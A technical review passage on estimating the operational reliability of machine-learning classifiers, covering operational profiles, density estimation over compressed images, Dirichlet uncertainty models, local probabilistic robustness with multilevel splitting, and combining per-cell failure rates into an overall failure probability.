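The tester also has to choose the regions, preferably before seeing any failures. Someone could hide the dusty failures by cutting their region into a hundred equal parts, each with an $m(R)$ of 0.00001. If the regions are too broad, a highly unusual example can qualify because it shares a region with ordinary failures. Making all regions the same size isn't neutral either. In the pixel example, a range of intensities 0.04 wide has a probability of about 0.07 around the dark pixel and 0.03 around the bright one, which reverses the order in the table. Le Lan and Dinh accept that the probabilities of regions depend on a deliberate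 choice, and see it as a more open way to build in prior knowledge. A description such as "stop signs through dust, against a low sun" has the advantage that other people can question it.

Zhao and colleagues had already come close to this definition in their paper on assessing reliability, where they weight each cell's failure rate by the total probability of the inputs in that cell.

### Why the definition excludes attackers

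Attackers, unlike dust, respond to the classifier. They look for inputs that it gets wrong and send those, and when the developer fixes these failures, they look for others. Their profile therefore depends on the classifier, so an assessor can't estimate it once and keep using it while the developer changes the model. This is a good reason to limit the definition to benign inputs, as Zhao and colleagues do.

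If a fraction $a$ of the inputs comes from attackers, the overall failure probability is

$$\lambda = (1-a)\,\lambda_{\text{benign}} + a\,\lambda_{\text{attack}}$$

Operational testing can estimate $\lambda_{\text{benign}}$, but $\lambda_{\text{attack}}$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it could rise suddenly if someone publishes a working attack. With a benign failure probability of 0.001 and attackers sending 1% of the inputs, $\lambda$ could be between 0.00099 and 0.01099.

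An average failure rate is also a poor measure of security when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a face-recognition lock admits a stranger on one random attempt in 100,000. An attacker who can make a million independent attempts will almost certainly get in, and one who can compute the model's gradients may need far fewer.

### Worst-case testing for security

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) connects worst-case testing with security, and the probability of failure with safety and reliability in benign settings. Worst-case methods check whether a norm ball contains any adversarial example, find how large the ball can be before it contains one, or search for the input in the ball with the highest loss.

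These answers are of limited use for reliability. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that every practical application accepts some risk, so nobody needs to prove that the probability of failure is exactly zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes adversarial training as overly conservative and proposes tolerating failure on a small proportion of perturbations, which reduces the loss of accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, report that researchers widely regard the probability of failure as a practical complement to worst-case robustness.

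The pmi complements worst-case tests, because a proportion of failures small enough to be harmless under random noise can still be disastrous when there is an attacker. If one image in a billion fails in a ball of $10^{3780}$ images, $10^{3771}$ images still fail. Random noise would need about a billion tries to hit one, while a gradient attack might find one in a few dozen steps. A developer who expects capable attackers therefore still needs worst-case tests, however low the pmi is.

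Worst-case tests on a norm ball don't establish security either. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than 8 levels. In his later paper on language models, Zhao says that reliability claims complement security arguments but don't replace them, and that a security argument needs a threat analysis. For road signs, that analysis would cover what attackers know about the classifier and whether they can alter the image file or only the sign.

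### Observed attacks as part of a profile

Excluding every malicious input would make no sense for a spam filter, whose main job is to handle them. An assessor can treat past attacks like any other data and include them in the profile as a separate component with its own share $a$ and failure rate. This is most defensible when there are many attackers and they change their methods slowly, for example if they send the same altered images for months. Reporting $\lambda_{\text{benign}}$ separately lets readers see how much of the result depends on the attackers' behaviour.

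The attack component needs an early expiry date because it can become obsolete as soon as the developer repairs the failures it revealed, which gives attackers a reason to try something else. If retraining cuts the filter's failure rate on last month's attacks from 20% to 1%, those attacks no longer work well, but next month's attackers may not use them. The component also describes only attacks that somebody noticed, so the most successful ones may be missing.

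## How an operational profile is estimated

Calling a failure operational implies that users will send similar inputs fairly often, so testers need an estimate of the operational profile. The coarsest estimates give each category of input a share of use, such as 20% for road signs under snow. More detailed ones assign probabilities to combinations of operating conditions, and the finest assign a probability density to every possible image. A finer profile can separate common inputs from rare ones more precisely, but it needs more data and is harder to check.

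### From customers down to operations

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a systematic way to build a profile, which a developer can start before anyone has used the product. The developer divides the expected use into smaller and smaller parts:

1. groups of customers, who buy the product
2. groups of users within each customer group
3. modes of the system, such as normal operation and maintenance
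4. functions that the users need in each mode
5. operations that carry out those functions in the finished system

Each part gets a share of the part above it, and multiplying the shares down the list gives the probability of each operation. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* describes an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when it finishes. In course slides on the method, Musa (1999) uses the example of a telephone system that forwards calls to its subscribers. One operation, handling a voice call that a subscriber without a pager answers, has a probability of 0.18.

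The same multiplication works for a classifier. Suppose 30% of a manufacturer's cars belong to a northern fleet, where 20% of the road signs are under snow, and 70% belong to a southern fleet, where 1% are. The share of snowy signs is then $0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 6.7\%$. This is correct only if every car reads the same number of signs. Otherwise, each fleet has to be weighted by its share of the signs read rather than its share of the cars. If northern cars read twice as many signs as southern ones, they read 46% of all the signs, and the share of snowy signs rises to 9.8%.

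Published statistics can give the wrong operational profile because they may count something other than the inputs a classifier receives. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from a German software company, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Wiesbrock calculates its true accuracy as 90.7%, using Germany's ratio of about three dogs to every four cats. That ratio counts animals, but the classifier's accuracy depends on the ratio of dog pictures to cat pictures it receives. A street camera would probably record far more dogs than cats, because people walk their dogs.

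Customers may also differ too much for one profile to describe them all. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile, which reduced many different customers to a set of environments that a test team could reproduce. For road signs, the configurations might be camera models and the usage might be kinds of road.

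Before release, most of these shares are informed guesses. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) suggests estimating the profile roughly from similar products and market research, and says the exact profile is difficult or impossible to know until the software is on the market.

### Counting from usage logs

Once people use the product, the developer can estimate the profile by counting logged inputs in each category. If a log contains $M$ inputs and $m_k$ of them belong to category $k$, the estimated share of that category is $m_k / M$.

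This requires categories that someone can recognize in the log, which aren't always available. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested language models that read the official hazard statements for chemical substances. They grouped the substances by how many statements each has. Incoming requests don't contain that number, so they note that sorting a real log would require something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

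A log can also be selective. Suppose that cars upload half of their pictures of snowy signs, because the classifier is often unsure about them, but only 5% of their other pictures. If snow makes up 10% of use, then out of 1,000 signs the developer receives 50 snowy pictures and 45 others, so snow makes up 53% of the log. The developer can recover the correct numbers, 100 and 900, by dividing each count by its upload probability, but only if those probabilities are known. It is simpler to have every car also upload a small random sample and to estimate the profile from that sample alone.

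Even a random sample leaves out people who refuse to share their data, and they may use the product differently from everyone else. Privacy rules can also prevent a developer from storing faces or medical images at all. The developer may still be able to estimate a coarse profile, because a device can count categories itself and send only the totals. Operators of language models already collect usage statistics of this kind. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from OpenAI and a privacy-focused tool called Clio as examples.

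Rare categories are hard to estimate even from an unbiased log. A category that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 10,000 inputs.

### Correcting class shares without labels

Logged images usually lack true labels, and labelling them takes human work. The classifier can label them, but its mistakes distort the count for each class. Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola showed in 2018 how to correct for this using only a classifier's outputs and its error rates on labelled data. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

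Classifier A from the factory example catches 80% of cracked parts and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In a month it flags 179 of 10,000 parts, which suggests that 1.79% of the parts are cracked. If the true share of cracked parts is $q$, the share that the classifier flags should be

$$0.80\,q + 0.01\,(1-q) = 0.0179$$

Solving this gives $q = 0.0079 / 0.79 = 0.01$, so 1% of the parts are cracked. The uncorrected count was nearly twice as high because most of the flagged parts were false alarms.

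With more classes, the error rates form a matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the classifier answers $i$ when the true class is $j$. If $\hat{r}$ lists the share of each answer in the log, the estimated class shares are $\hat{q} = C^{-1}\hat{r}$. The matrix must have an inverse, so the method cannot separate two classes if the classifier gives each answer with the same probability for both.

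The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of the classes change while the images within each class stay the same. Suppose the factory is dimmer than the laboratory, and the classifier now flags 2% of sound parts. It would flag 278 parts, and the formula would give a share of 2.25%, more than twice the true share. The tester couldn't detect this mistake from the log of answers, because a factory with good lighting and more cracks would also produce 278 flagged parts. The tester can detect it by having someone label a small random sample from the factory.

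The error rates on the labelled data also need to be precise. If the tester measured the 1% false-alarm rate on 1,000 sound parts, that rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. This alone gives the estimated share of cracked parts a standard error of about 0.4 points. Sampling variation in the 10,000 logged parts contributes less than 0.2 points, so a longer log would help much less than a larger labelled set.

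### Operating conditions with probabilities attached

Class shares don't cover weather, lighting or location. Engineers of automated vehicles describe these in an operational design domain, a specification of the conditions in which a system has to work. It ordinarily lists the conditions that can occur, but not how often they occur. Wiesbrock adds their probabilities, using automatic train operation as the main example.

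The description starts as an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. For instance, a track section has a length, a curvature and a direction, and each property has a few classes such as "short" or "very curved". Each combination of classes is one cell of a partition. Wiesbrock uses the term "probabilistically extended ontology" for an ontology with a probability for each cell.

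Nobody can enter all these probabilities by hand, since ten properties with four classes each already produce 1,048,576 combinations. The modeller therefore specifies only how common each class is on its own and simple rules for how properties depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the rest. The rules can greatly affect the result. If it rains 20% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, independence implies that rain and darkness coincide 8% of the time. Without independence, the overlap could be anywhere from 0%, if it rains only by day, to 20%, if it rains only at night. For a classifier that fails mainly on wet roads in the dark, how rain and darkness depend on each other could matter more than how common either one is.

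Wiesbrock uses a uniformity hypothesis to decide how finely to divide the conditions. The modeller keeps dividing them until the system is likely to have the same failure rate on every sample from a given cell. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of dusty stop signs, but all of these failures happen in the quarter of pictures with a low sun, where the rate is 20%. The cell "dusty stop sign" is then too coarse, because if the share of low-sun pictures doubles in winter, the cell's failure rate doubles too, even though the share of dusty signs hasn't changed. After splitting the cell by the height of the sun, the tester needs to know only how common each of the two new cells is.

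Testers don't know the failure rates before testing, and in a reliable system they see too few failures to compare small cells afterwards. Wiesbrock concedes that systematic refinement is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends modelling as finely as one can. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for finding bad divisions than for proving that a division is good. If failures cluster within a cell around a property that the ontology leaves out, the modeller should add that property.

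The finished profile also supports a rule for when to stop testing. The tester draws cells according to their probabilities, turns each into a concrete test case and counts the failures. To estimate the failure probability to within a margin $d$, the number of tests should be at least

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured failure rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if $\hat{p}$ is lower than the permitted failure probability by more than $d$. If the limit is 0.01, the tester expects a rate of 0.005 and chooses $d = 0.004$, the formula requires about 1,200 tests. Six failures would then be a pass, since 0.005 plus 0.004 is below 0.01.

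This formula depends on a normal approximation, which is rough when there are only six failures. An exact 95% interval for the same result extends to nearly 0.011, so it would not quite support the claim. The rule also depends on the modelled profile being correct. Testers can use it to decide when they have enough samples from the model, but running more of them can't show that the model has the wrong amount of rain.

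If test results already exist, the tester can assign each old test to its cell and reweight the results to match the profile. This works only if the old tests cover every cell that occurs in use. Wiesbrock warns that the statistical confidence also has to be recalculated.

### Densities over compressed images

Hand-made categories can leave out an important condition, such as a kind of glare nobody thought of. A density estimate doesn't need named conditions because it learns from the images which kinds are common.

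The standard tool is kernel density estimation. It places a small smooth bump on each of $n$ data points and averages them:

$$\widehat{Op}(z) = \frac{1}{n\,h^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{z - z_j}{h}\right)$$

- $z$ is the place where the tester wants to know the density, and $z_j$ is the $j$-th data point.
- $d$ is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe each point.
- $K$ is the kernel, the shape of the bump, which is often a Gaussian bell curve.
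- $h$ is the bandwidth, the width of the bump.

The bandwidth controls how far the estimate generalizes from the data. Suppose a log contains three pictures with fog scores of 1, 2 and 6. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the estimated density at a score of 4 is 0.0002, so such fog seems almost impossible. With a bandwidth of 2, the density is 0.10, and the same fog seems ordinary. Cross-validation is a common way to choose the bandwidth. It tries several values and keeps the one that gives the highest density to data points left out of the fit.

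Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a unit square. They divided the square into 250 by 250 cells and estimated each cell's probability as the density at its centre multiplied by its area. They chose a bandwidth of 0.2 by cross-validation. This is fifty times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells get nearly the same probability and the profile's resolution is much coarser than the grid's.

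Images have too many dimensions for this to work directly. Zhao and colleagues name two main obstacles. One is choosing the bandwidth, which becomes a matrix when the bumps can have different widths and slants. The other is the memory and computation needed to store the data and evaluate the density. A full bandwidth matrix has about 4.7 million separate entries for a 32 by 32 colour image, compared with 36 for data with eight dimensions.

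Testers therefore compress the images first, usually with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from that list. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, so every image corresponds to a Gaussian distribution in the latent space. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps these distributions close to a simple standard distribution.

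Huang and colleagues fit the density by averaging these clouds. The means serve as the data points $z_j$, and each image's bandwidth is the standard deviation from the encoder, so there is no need to choose one. However, the encoder learned those standard deviations to reconstruct images, and there is no particular reason they should match the spread of future inputs.

To measure how much an estimate depends on the particular images in the dataset, Zhao and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw $n$ points from the original $n$ with replacement, so that some points appear several times and others not at all, and fit the density again. After $B$ repetitions, the variance at $z$ is

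$$\hat{\sigma}_B^2(z) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\widehat{Op}^{\,b}(z) - \hat{\mu}_B(z)\right)^2$$

where $\widehat{Op}^{\,b}$ is the density from repetition $b$ and $\hat{\mu}_B$ is the average of all of them. A large variance means that a different sample of the same size could have given quite a different answer. But every repetition reuses the original images. If they came from a snowy country and the cars will drive in a desert, all the repetitions will agree on the wrong climate.

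### What the published checks measure

Huang and colleagues checked their density by sampling 1,000 points from it, decoding them into images and comparing these with the training data. They measured the difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and covariance of the features that a network trained on other photographs computes for each set of images. A lower distance means a closer match. As a baseline, they also decoded points spread uniformly over the latent space.

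In a separate check, they clustered the latent representations and scored how well the clusters matched the true classes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Match between clusters and classes | Distance, fitted density | Distance, uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | 0.565 | 0.395 | 13.745 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4 | 0.594 | 0.936 | 90.235 |
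| SVHN (house numbers) | 4 | about 0.01 | 0.961 | 141.134 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8 | 0.105 | 0.285 | 12.053 |
| CelebA (faces) | 32 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 8.907 |

The fitted density does better than the baseline on every dataset, by a factor of 35 on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that its samples resemble the training images much more than random latent points do. The baseline is weak, though, since most of a uniform latent space may correspond to no sensible image. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the same paper, slightly altered CIFAR-10 images have a distance of about 66 from their originals, so the two sets of measurements are almost certainly on different scales.

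The comparison doesn't measure how closely the samples resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use. About a tenth of the digits in MNIST are zeros. If a bank uses the classifier to read amounts on cheques, zeros could be far more common. A density that produces zeros a tenth of the time would still score well against MNIST, and one fitted to real cheques would score worse. A more relevant check would compare the samples with bank images that the tester didn't use to fit the density.

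The density can miss important features even of the training data. For SVHN, the clusters have almost no relation to the digits in the pictures, although the Fréchet distance looks acceptable. The four latent numbers probably capture features such as background colour and brightness, so a tester would learn very little from this density about how common pictures of a 7 are. The variational autoencoder still did slightly better than principal component analysis, an older compression method, on all five datasets, so the problem is not unique to one technique.

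### Where density estimates go wrong

A density model can also assign higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data than to images that resemble it. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. They found similar behaviour in several kinds of generative model, including variational autoencoders.

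Two later papers, both from 2020, offered explanations. Joan Serrà and colleagues found that simple images, which compress well, tend to get high likelihoods whatever their content. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that one widely used type of model mainly learns how neighbouring pixels relate, and these relations are similar in many kinds of photograph.

These experiments used the likelihood of whole images, whereas Huang and colleagues estimate density in a latent space, so their method may not fail in exactly the same way. But it has a related weakness. An encoder assigns a position to every image, including kinds absent from its training data, and it may place an image of a new kind among the training images because it does not encode the features that distinguish them. A tester can easily check for this by running some clearly irrelevant images through the estimator. If pictures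 of kitchens get a high density in a road-sign profile, the density should not guide the tests.

Even after the images are compressed, samples still rarely fall near the densest point. In eight dimensions, which Huang and colleagues used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, only about 0.2% of samples from a standard Gaussian fall within one unit of its centre. Drawing test cases at random from the density is safer than searching its peak, because each region then receives tests in proportion to its probability.

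### Simulated data and checks against use

The data for a density estimate need no labels, so they are easier to obtain than a test set. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, historical data from earlier applications, and datasets that experts have rescaled using their knowledge. They regard collecting such data as an engineering problem that depends on the application.

Simulation is useful for rare conditions, since a program can render a thousand snowy signs in minutes. But it can't show how common snow is, because someone has to set that frequency. The rendered pictures may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier. One way to check is to train a second classifier to tell simulated pictures from real ones of the same conditions. If it nearly always succeeds, the two kinds of picture differ detectably, and the tester should find out whether the differences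 change the failure rate. Accuracy no better than chance is some evidence that the pictures are similar, although a stronger classifier might still find a difference.

The best way to test an estimated profile is to compare it with fresh data from use. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in a beta test, a trial with early users, differed from what its developers expected. The developers attributed this to differences in the operational profile. Comparing the estimated and observed profiles directly is better than waiting for surprising failure rates, because failures are rare and can have other causes.

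*Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) gives an invented example of how clear such a comparison can be. Before a web service is released, an assessor assumes what share of its requests will fall into each of five categories. The service then receives its first 4,000 requests.

| Category | Assumed share | Expected requests | Observed requests |
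|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 400 | 300 |
| 2 | 20% | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 40% | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 200 | 400 |

A chi-squared test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. Here the total is 231. If the assumed profile were correct, the total would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. The profile is clearly wrong, mostly because category 5 is twice as common as the assessor thought.

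### Stating how uncertain the profile is

A single number for each share hides how much data lies behind it. Pietrantuono and colleagues therefore replace the fixed shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all possible sets of shares that add up to 1. For shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ its density is proportional to

$$p_1^{\alpha_1 - 1}\, p_2^{\alpha_2 - 1} \cdots p_K^{\alpha_K - 1}$$

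The parameters $\alpha_k$ behave like counts. An assessor with no prior knowledge can start with every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1 and then add the number of logged inputs in each category. If $A$ is the sum of the parameters, the expected value and variance of each share are

$$E[p_k] = \frac{\alpha_k}{A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Var}[p_k] = \frac{\alpha_k\,(A - \alpha_k)}{A^2\,(A+1)}$$

In the example, Pietrantuono and colleagues use the observed counts directly as parameters. Category 1 then has an expected share of 300/4,000, or 7.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. With 40 requests in the same proportions, the expected share would still be 7.5%, but the standard deviation would be 4.1 percentage points.

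They combine this distribution with another for the failure probability in each category, so the final estimate reflects both kinds of uncertainty. They also offer a version for changing profiles, which can give less weight to old data. They assume that the mix of inputs within each category stays the same even when the categories' shares change. If "stop sign" is a single category, for example, the model will not capture an increase in the share of stop signs seen in snow.

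The choice of starting parameters matters when the log is short. Suppose a new fleet has logged 40 road signs, three of them under snow, and the tester uses the four categories daylight, dusk, rain and snow. If each category's parameter starts at 1, the expected share of snow is $(3+1)/(40+4) = 9.1\%$. If the tester then divides daylight into ten categories, for 13 in total, and again starts each at 1, the expected share of snow falls by about a sixth, to $(3+1)/(40+13) = 7.5\%$, even though the log has not changed.

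Tunctürk and colleagues argue that a single Dirichlet starting point is rarely defensible with so little data, and use the imprecise Dirichlet model instead. It fixes only the total weight $s$ of the starting parameters and allows every possible way of dividing that weight among the categories. The expected share then becomes a range:

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \;\le\; E[p_k] \;\le\; \frac{m_k + s}{M+s}$$

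At the lower end, none of the starting weight belongs to category $k$, and at the upper end all of it does. Common choices for $s$ are 1 and 2. With $s = 2$ and 3 snowy signs among 40, the range for snow runs from $3/42 = 7.1\%$ to $5/42 = 11.9\%$, however many kinds of daylight the tester distinguishes. With 300 snowy signs among 4,000, the range narrows to between 7.50% and 7.55%. A category that has not yet appeared among 40 signs gets a range from 0 to 4.8%, so the tester cannot dismiss it just because it is missing from a short log.

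The range from 7.1% to 11.9% covers only the uncertainty about the starting point, so the true share may well lie outside it. Forty signs are a small sample, and chance could easily have produced three snowy ones from a quite different share. With the 95% intervals at both ends of the range included, the share of snow could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 23%.

None of these intervals accounts for the error that arises when a log is selective or comes from the wrong country. The tester has to add that uncertainty by judgement, for example by considering several candidate profiles that knowledgeable people find plausible. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* recommends choosing a test plan that does reasonably well under all the candidates, because the best plan for one profile can perform quite badly under another. It is less clear how precise the profile needs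 to be. Pietrantuono and colleagues found that earlier studies disagree. Some reported that errors in the profile hardly affect reliability estimates, while another found that the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile.

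## Combining the profile with robustness around each input

To calculate the pmi from an operational profile, an assessor also needs the classifier's failure rate on each kind of input. Testing a single image isn't enough to estimate that rate, because a classifier may give different answers to images that differ only in noise. Dong and colleagues randomly changed each pixel value in one CIFAR-10 image by up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels. An ordinarily trained classifier mislabelled 42% of these variations. Testing only the original image would have produced a single success or failure and would not have revealed this failure rate.

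A finer profile doesn't solve this, because the variations all show the same object in the same place and light, and no practical list of categories would separate them. Zhao similarly points out that rewording a prompt can change a language model's answer even when the task stays the same.

### How much of a neighbourhood fails

Local probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model answers correctly on a random variation of one input. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness by a probability of this kind. For a region $\eta$ around a seed with label $y$, Zhao and colleagues write it as

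$$R(\eta, y) = \int_{x \in \eta} I\{M(x) = y\}\; Op(x \mid x \in \eta)\, dx$$

- $M(x)$ is the classifier's answer, and the indicator $I$ is 1 if that answer is $y$ and 0 otherwise.
- $Op(x \mid x \in \eta)$ is the local distribution, which describes how likely each input in the region is, given that the next input falls somewhere in it.

The local failure probability is $1 - R(\eta, y)$, where $y$ must be the true label. If $y$ were the predicted label, a classifier that labels every image "dog" would have a failure probability of zero, even though it misclassifies every image of anything else.

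Most earlier work checked only whether the region contains any adversarial example. Webb and colleagues object that this doesn't measure how common the failures are, and that the time needed to prove there are none can grow extremely fast with the size of the network.

In practice, a correctly classified input nearly always has an adversarial example close to it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ResNet18, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel. AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, succeeded on essentially every image the classifier had labelled correctly. Uniform random noise within the same limit made the classifier fail only 2.8% of the time.

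A yes-or-no answer can also hide large differences between classifiers. Dong and colleagues ran AI2, which tries to prove that a norm ball contains no adversarial examples, on four classifiers with one seed each, and it found no proof for any of them. The estimated local failure probability was 0.42 for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier and less than $10^{-18}$ for the other three. Two of those three values are almost exactly $e^{-50}$, so they probably mark the point where the estimation program stopped rather than a measured probability.

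Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could use a proof for part of a region to get a cautious estimate, by counting only the unproven part as failing. For images, this barely improves the estimate. Suppose a proof covers a cube with 99% of the region's width. In 3,072 dimensions, that cube contains $0.99^{3072}$ of the region's volume, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, so practically the whole region would still count as failing.

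### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

The obvious way to estimate a local failure probability $p$ is to draw random variations of the input and count the failures. This works well when failures are common, such as when 42% of the variations fail. After $n$ samples, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ times $p$. With $p = 10^{-12}$, a tester would need about nine trillion images to reduce the standard error to a third of $p$.

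Webb and colleagues instead use adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. The method needs a score for how close the classifier is to failing on an image. The classifier computes a number for each label before it converts them into probabilities, and the score $s(x)$ is the highest number for any wrong label minus the number for the right one. A score of $-8$ means the classifier gets the image right by a wide margin, and a score of 0 or more means failure.

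1. Draw $N$ random variations of the seed from the local distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level so that a fixed fraction of the images, such as the highest-scoring tenth, reaches it. If that level would be above 0, set it to 0.
3. Record the fraction of images that reach the level and discard the rest.
4. Copy the surviving images at random until there are $N$ again.
5. Move each copy by many small random steps. If the local distribution is uniform, accept a step whenever the new image stays inside the region and its score stays at or above the level. Otherwise, leave the image where it was.
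6. Return to step 2 with the new images, and stop once the level is 0.

The product of the recorded fractions estimates the failure probability, because

$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

where $L_1, \dots, L_K$ are the successive levels, $L_0 = -\infty$ and $L_K = 0$. The random steps in step 5 are needed because identical copies would provide no new information about how to reach the next level. An invented run might go as follows.

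| Round | Level | Fraction reaching it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, so a probability of $10^{-12}$ takes only about twelve rounds. With 1,000 images and 100 random steps per image in each round, the classifier would run about 1.1 million times. The error would be, at best, about a third of the true value, and simple sampling would need those nine trillion images to match it. The method also produces a set of failing images that a developer could use for repair.

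If the region contains no failures, the levels rise towards 0 without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a probability of zero. This result is weaker than a proof that there are no failures, because the procedure can miss a small pocket of them among images that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. The scores of those images don't indicate that failures are nearby, so the procedure may discard all of them in the first round and move towards a different part of the region.

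Dong and colleagues compared their estimates with simple sampling on CORONET, a model that helps doctors judge how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The results agreed, and their method found rare failures much more easily when the changes to the input were tiny. But CORONET takes only 11 inputs, so the space to search for small clusters of failures is far smaller than it is for an image.

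### Which label the neighbours should have

Counting failures among random variations requires the true label of every variation, and nobody can label millions of noisy images by hand, so Zhao and colleagues give each variation the label of its seed. They justify this by r-separation, the observation that images of different true classes in a dataset lie at least $2r$ apart. They credit this observation to a 2020 paper by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, who found that in real image datasets $r$ is normally 3 to 7 times the radius of the norm balls that robustness researchers use.

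Because of this separation, if a tester draws a ball with a radius smaller than $r$ around every seed, every image gets at most one label. An image in the balls of two seeds from different classes would be less than $r$ away from both, so the seeds would be less than $2r$ apart, which contradicts the separation.

However, the argument doesn't prove that this label is correct. It concerns distances between the images in a dataset, and the dataset may lack the difficult cases. Suppose a faint crack in a factory part darkens a few dozen pixels by 6 levels. A ball of 8 levels around the photograph of a sound part then contains a photograph of the same part with the crack. To count as robust, a classifier that correctly labels the first photograph as sound must give the second the same label and miss the crack.

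The estimate of $r$ is also likely to be too large. Testers estimate it from the smallest distance between differently labelled images in their data, and adding images can only reduce that distance. In the example with points in a unit square, Zhao and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.004013 and made their cells 0.004 wide, which left a margin of 0.3%. In another artificial dataset with more densely packed points, the distance was only 0.002001. If two classes meet along a boundary, as they often do in artificial data, the distance will shrink towards zero as the tester collects more points. Zhao and colleagues recommend monitoring $r$ and dividing the space again if it changes significantly.

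### From cells to a failure probability

Once the cells have labels, the assessor can combine their failure probabilities with the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues call the result a reliability assessment model, meaning a statistical model that turns test evidence and a profile into an estimate or bound on failure probability. They divide the input space into $m$ cells $c_1, \dots, c_m$ that don't overlap. The integral that defines the pmi then splits into one integral for each cell:

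$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \int_{c_i} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

Let $Op_i$ be the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$. Inside the cell, $Op(x)$ equals $Op_i$ multiplied by the local distribution $Op(x \mid x \in c_i)$. Taking $Op_i$ outside the integral leaves the local failure probability $\lambda_i$, so

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

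This equation is exact, and errors enter only when the assessor estimates the quantities in it. Zhao and colleagues estimate each $Op_i$ by kernel density estimation, and each $\lambda_i$ by drawing random inputs from the cell. How they choose a cell's true label depends on the data in it:

- If all the known data points in the cell have the same label, the cell takes that label.
- If the cell contains no data, they run the classifier on random inputs from it and use the most common answer as the true label.
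- If the cell contains points with different labels, they set its failure probability to 1 as a precaution.

Estimates of $Op_i$ and $\lambda_i$ both have a variance. If the two are independent, the variance of their product has three terms, and the variance of the pmi is the sum over all the cells:

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( E[\lambda_i]^2\, V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]^2\, V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\, V[Op_i] \Big)$$

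The assessor adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimated pmi to get an upper bound with 97.5% confidence. This assumes that the error is roughly normally distributed.

### An example with three cells

Suppose that an input space has only three cells. The tester draws 1,000 random inputs from each and sees 2, 20 and 300 failures.

| Cell | Share of use | Standard deviation of the share | Local failure probability | Contribution to pmi | Contribution to variance |
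|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.0000010 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.0000016 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.0150 | 0.0000095 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.0214 | 0.0000121 |

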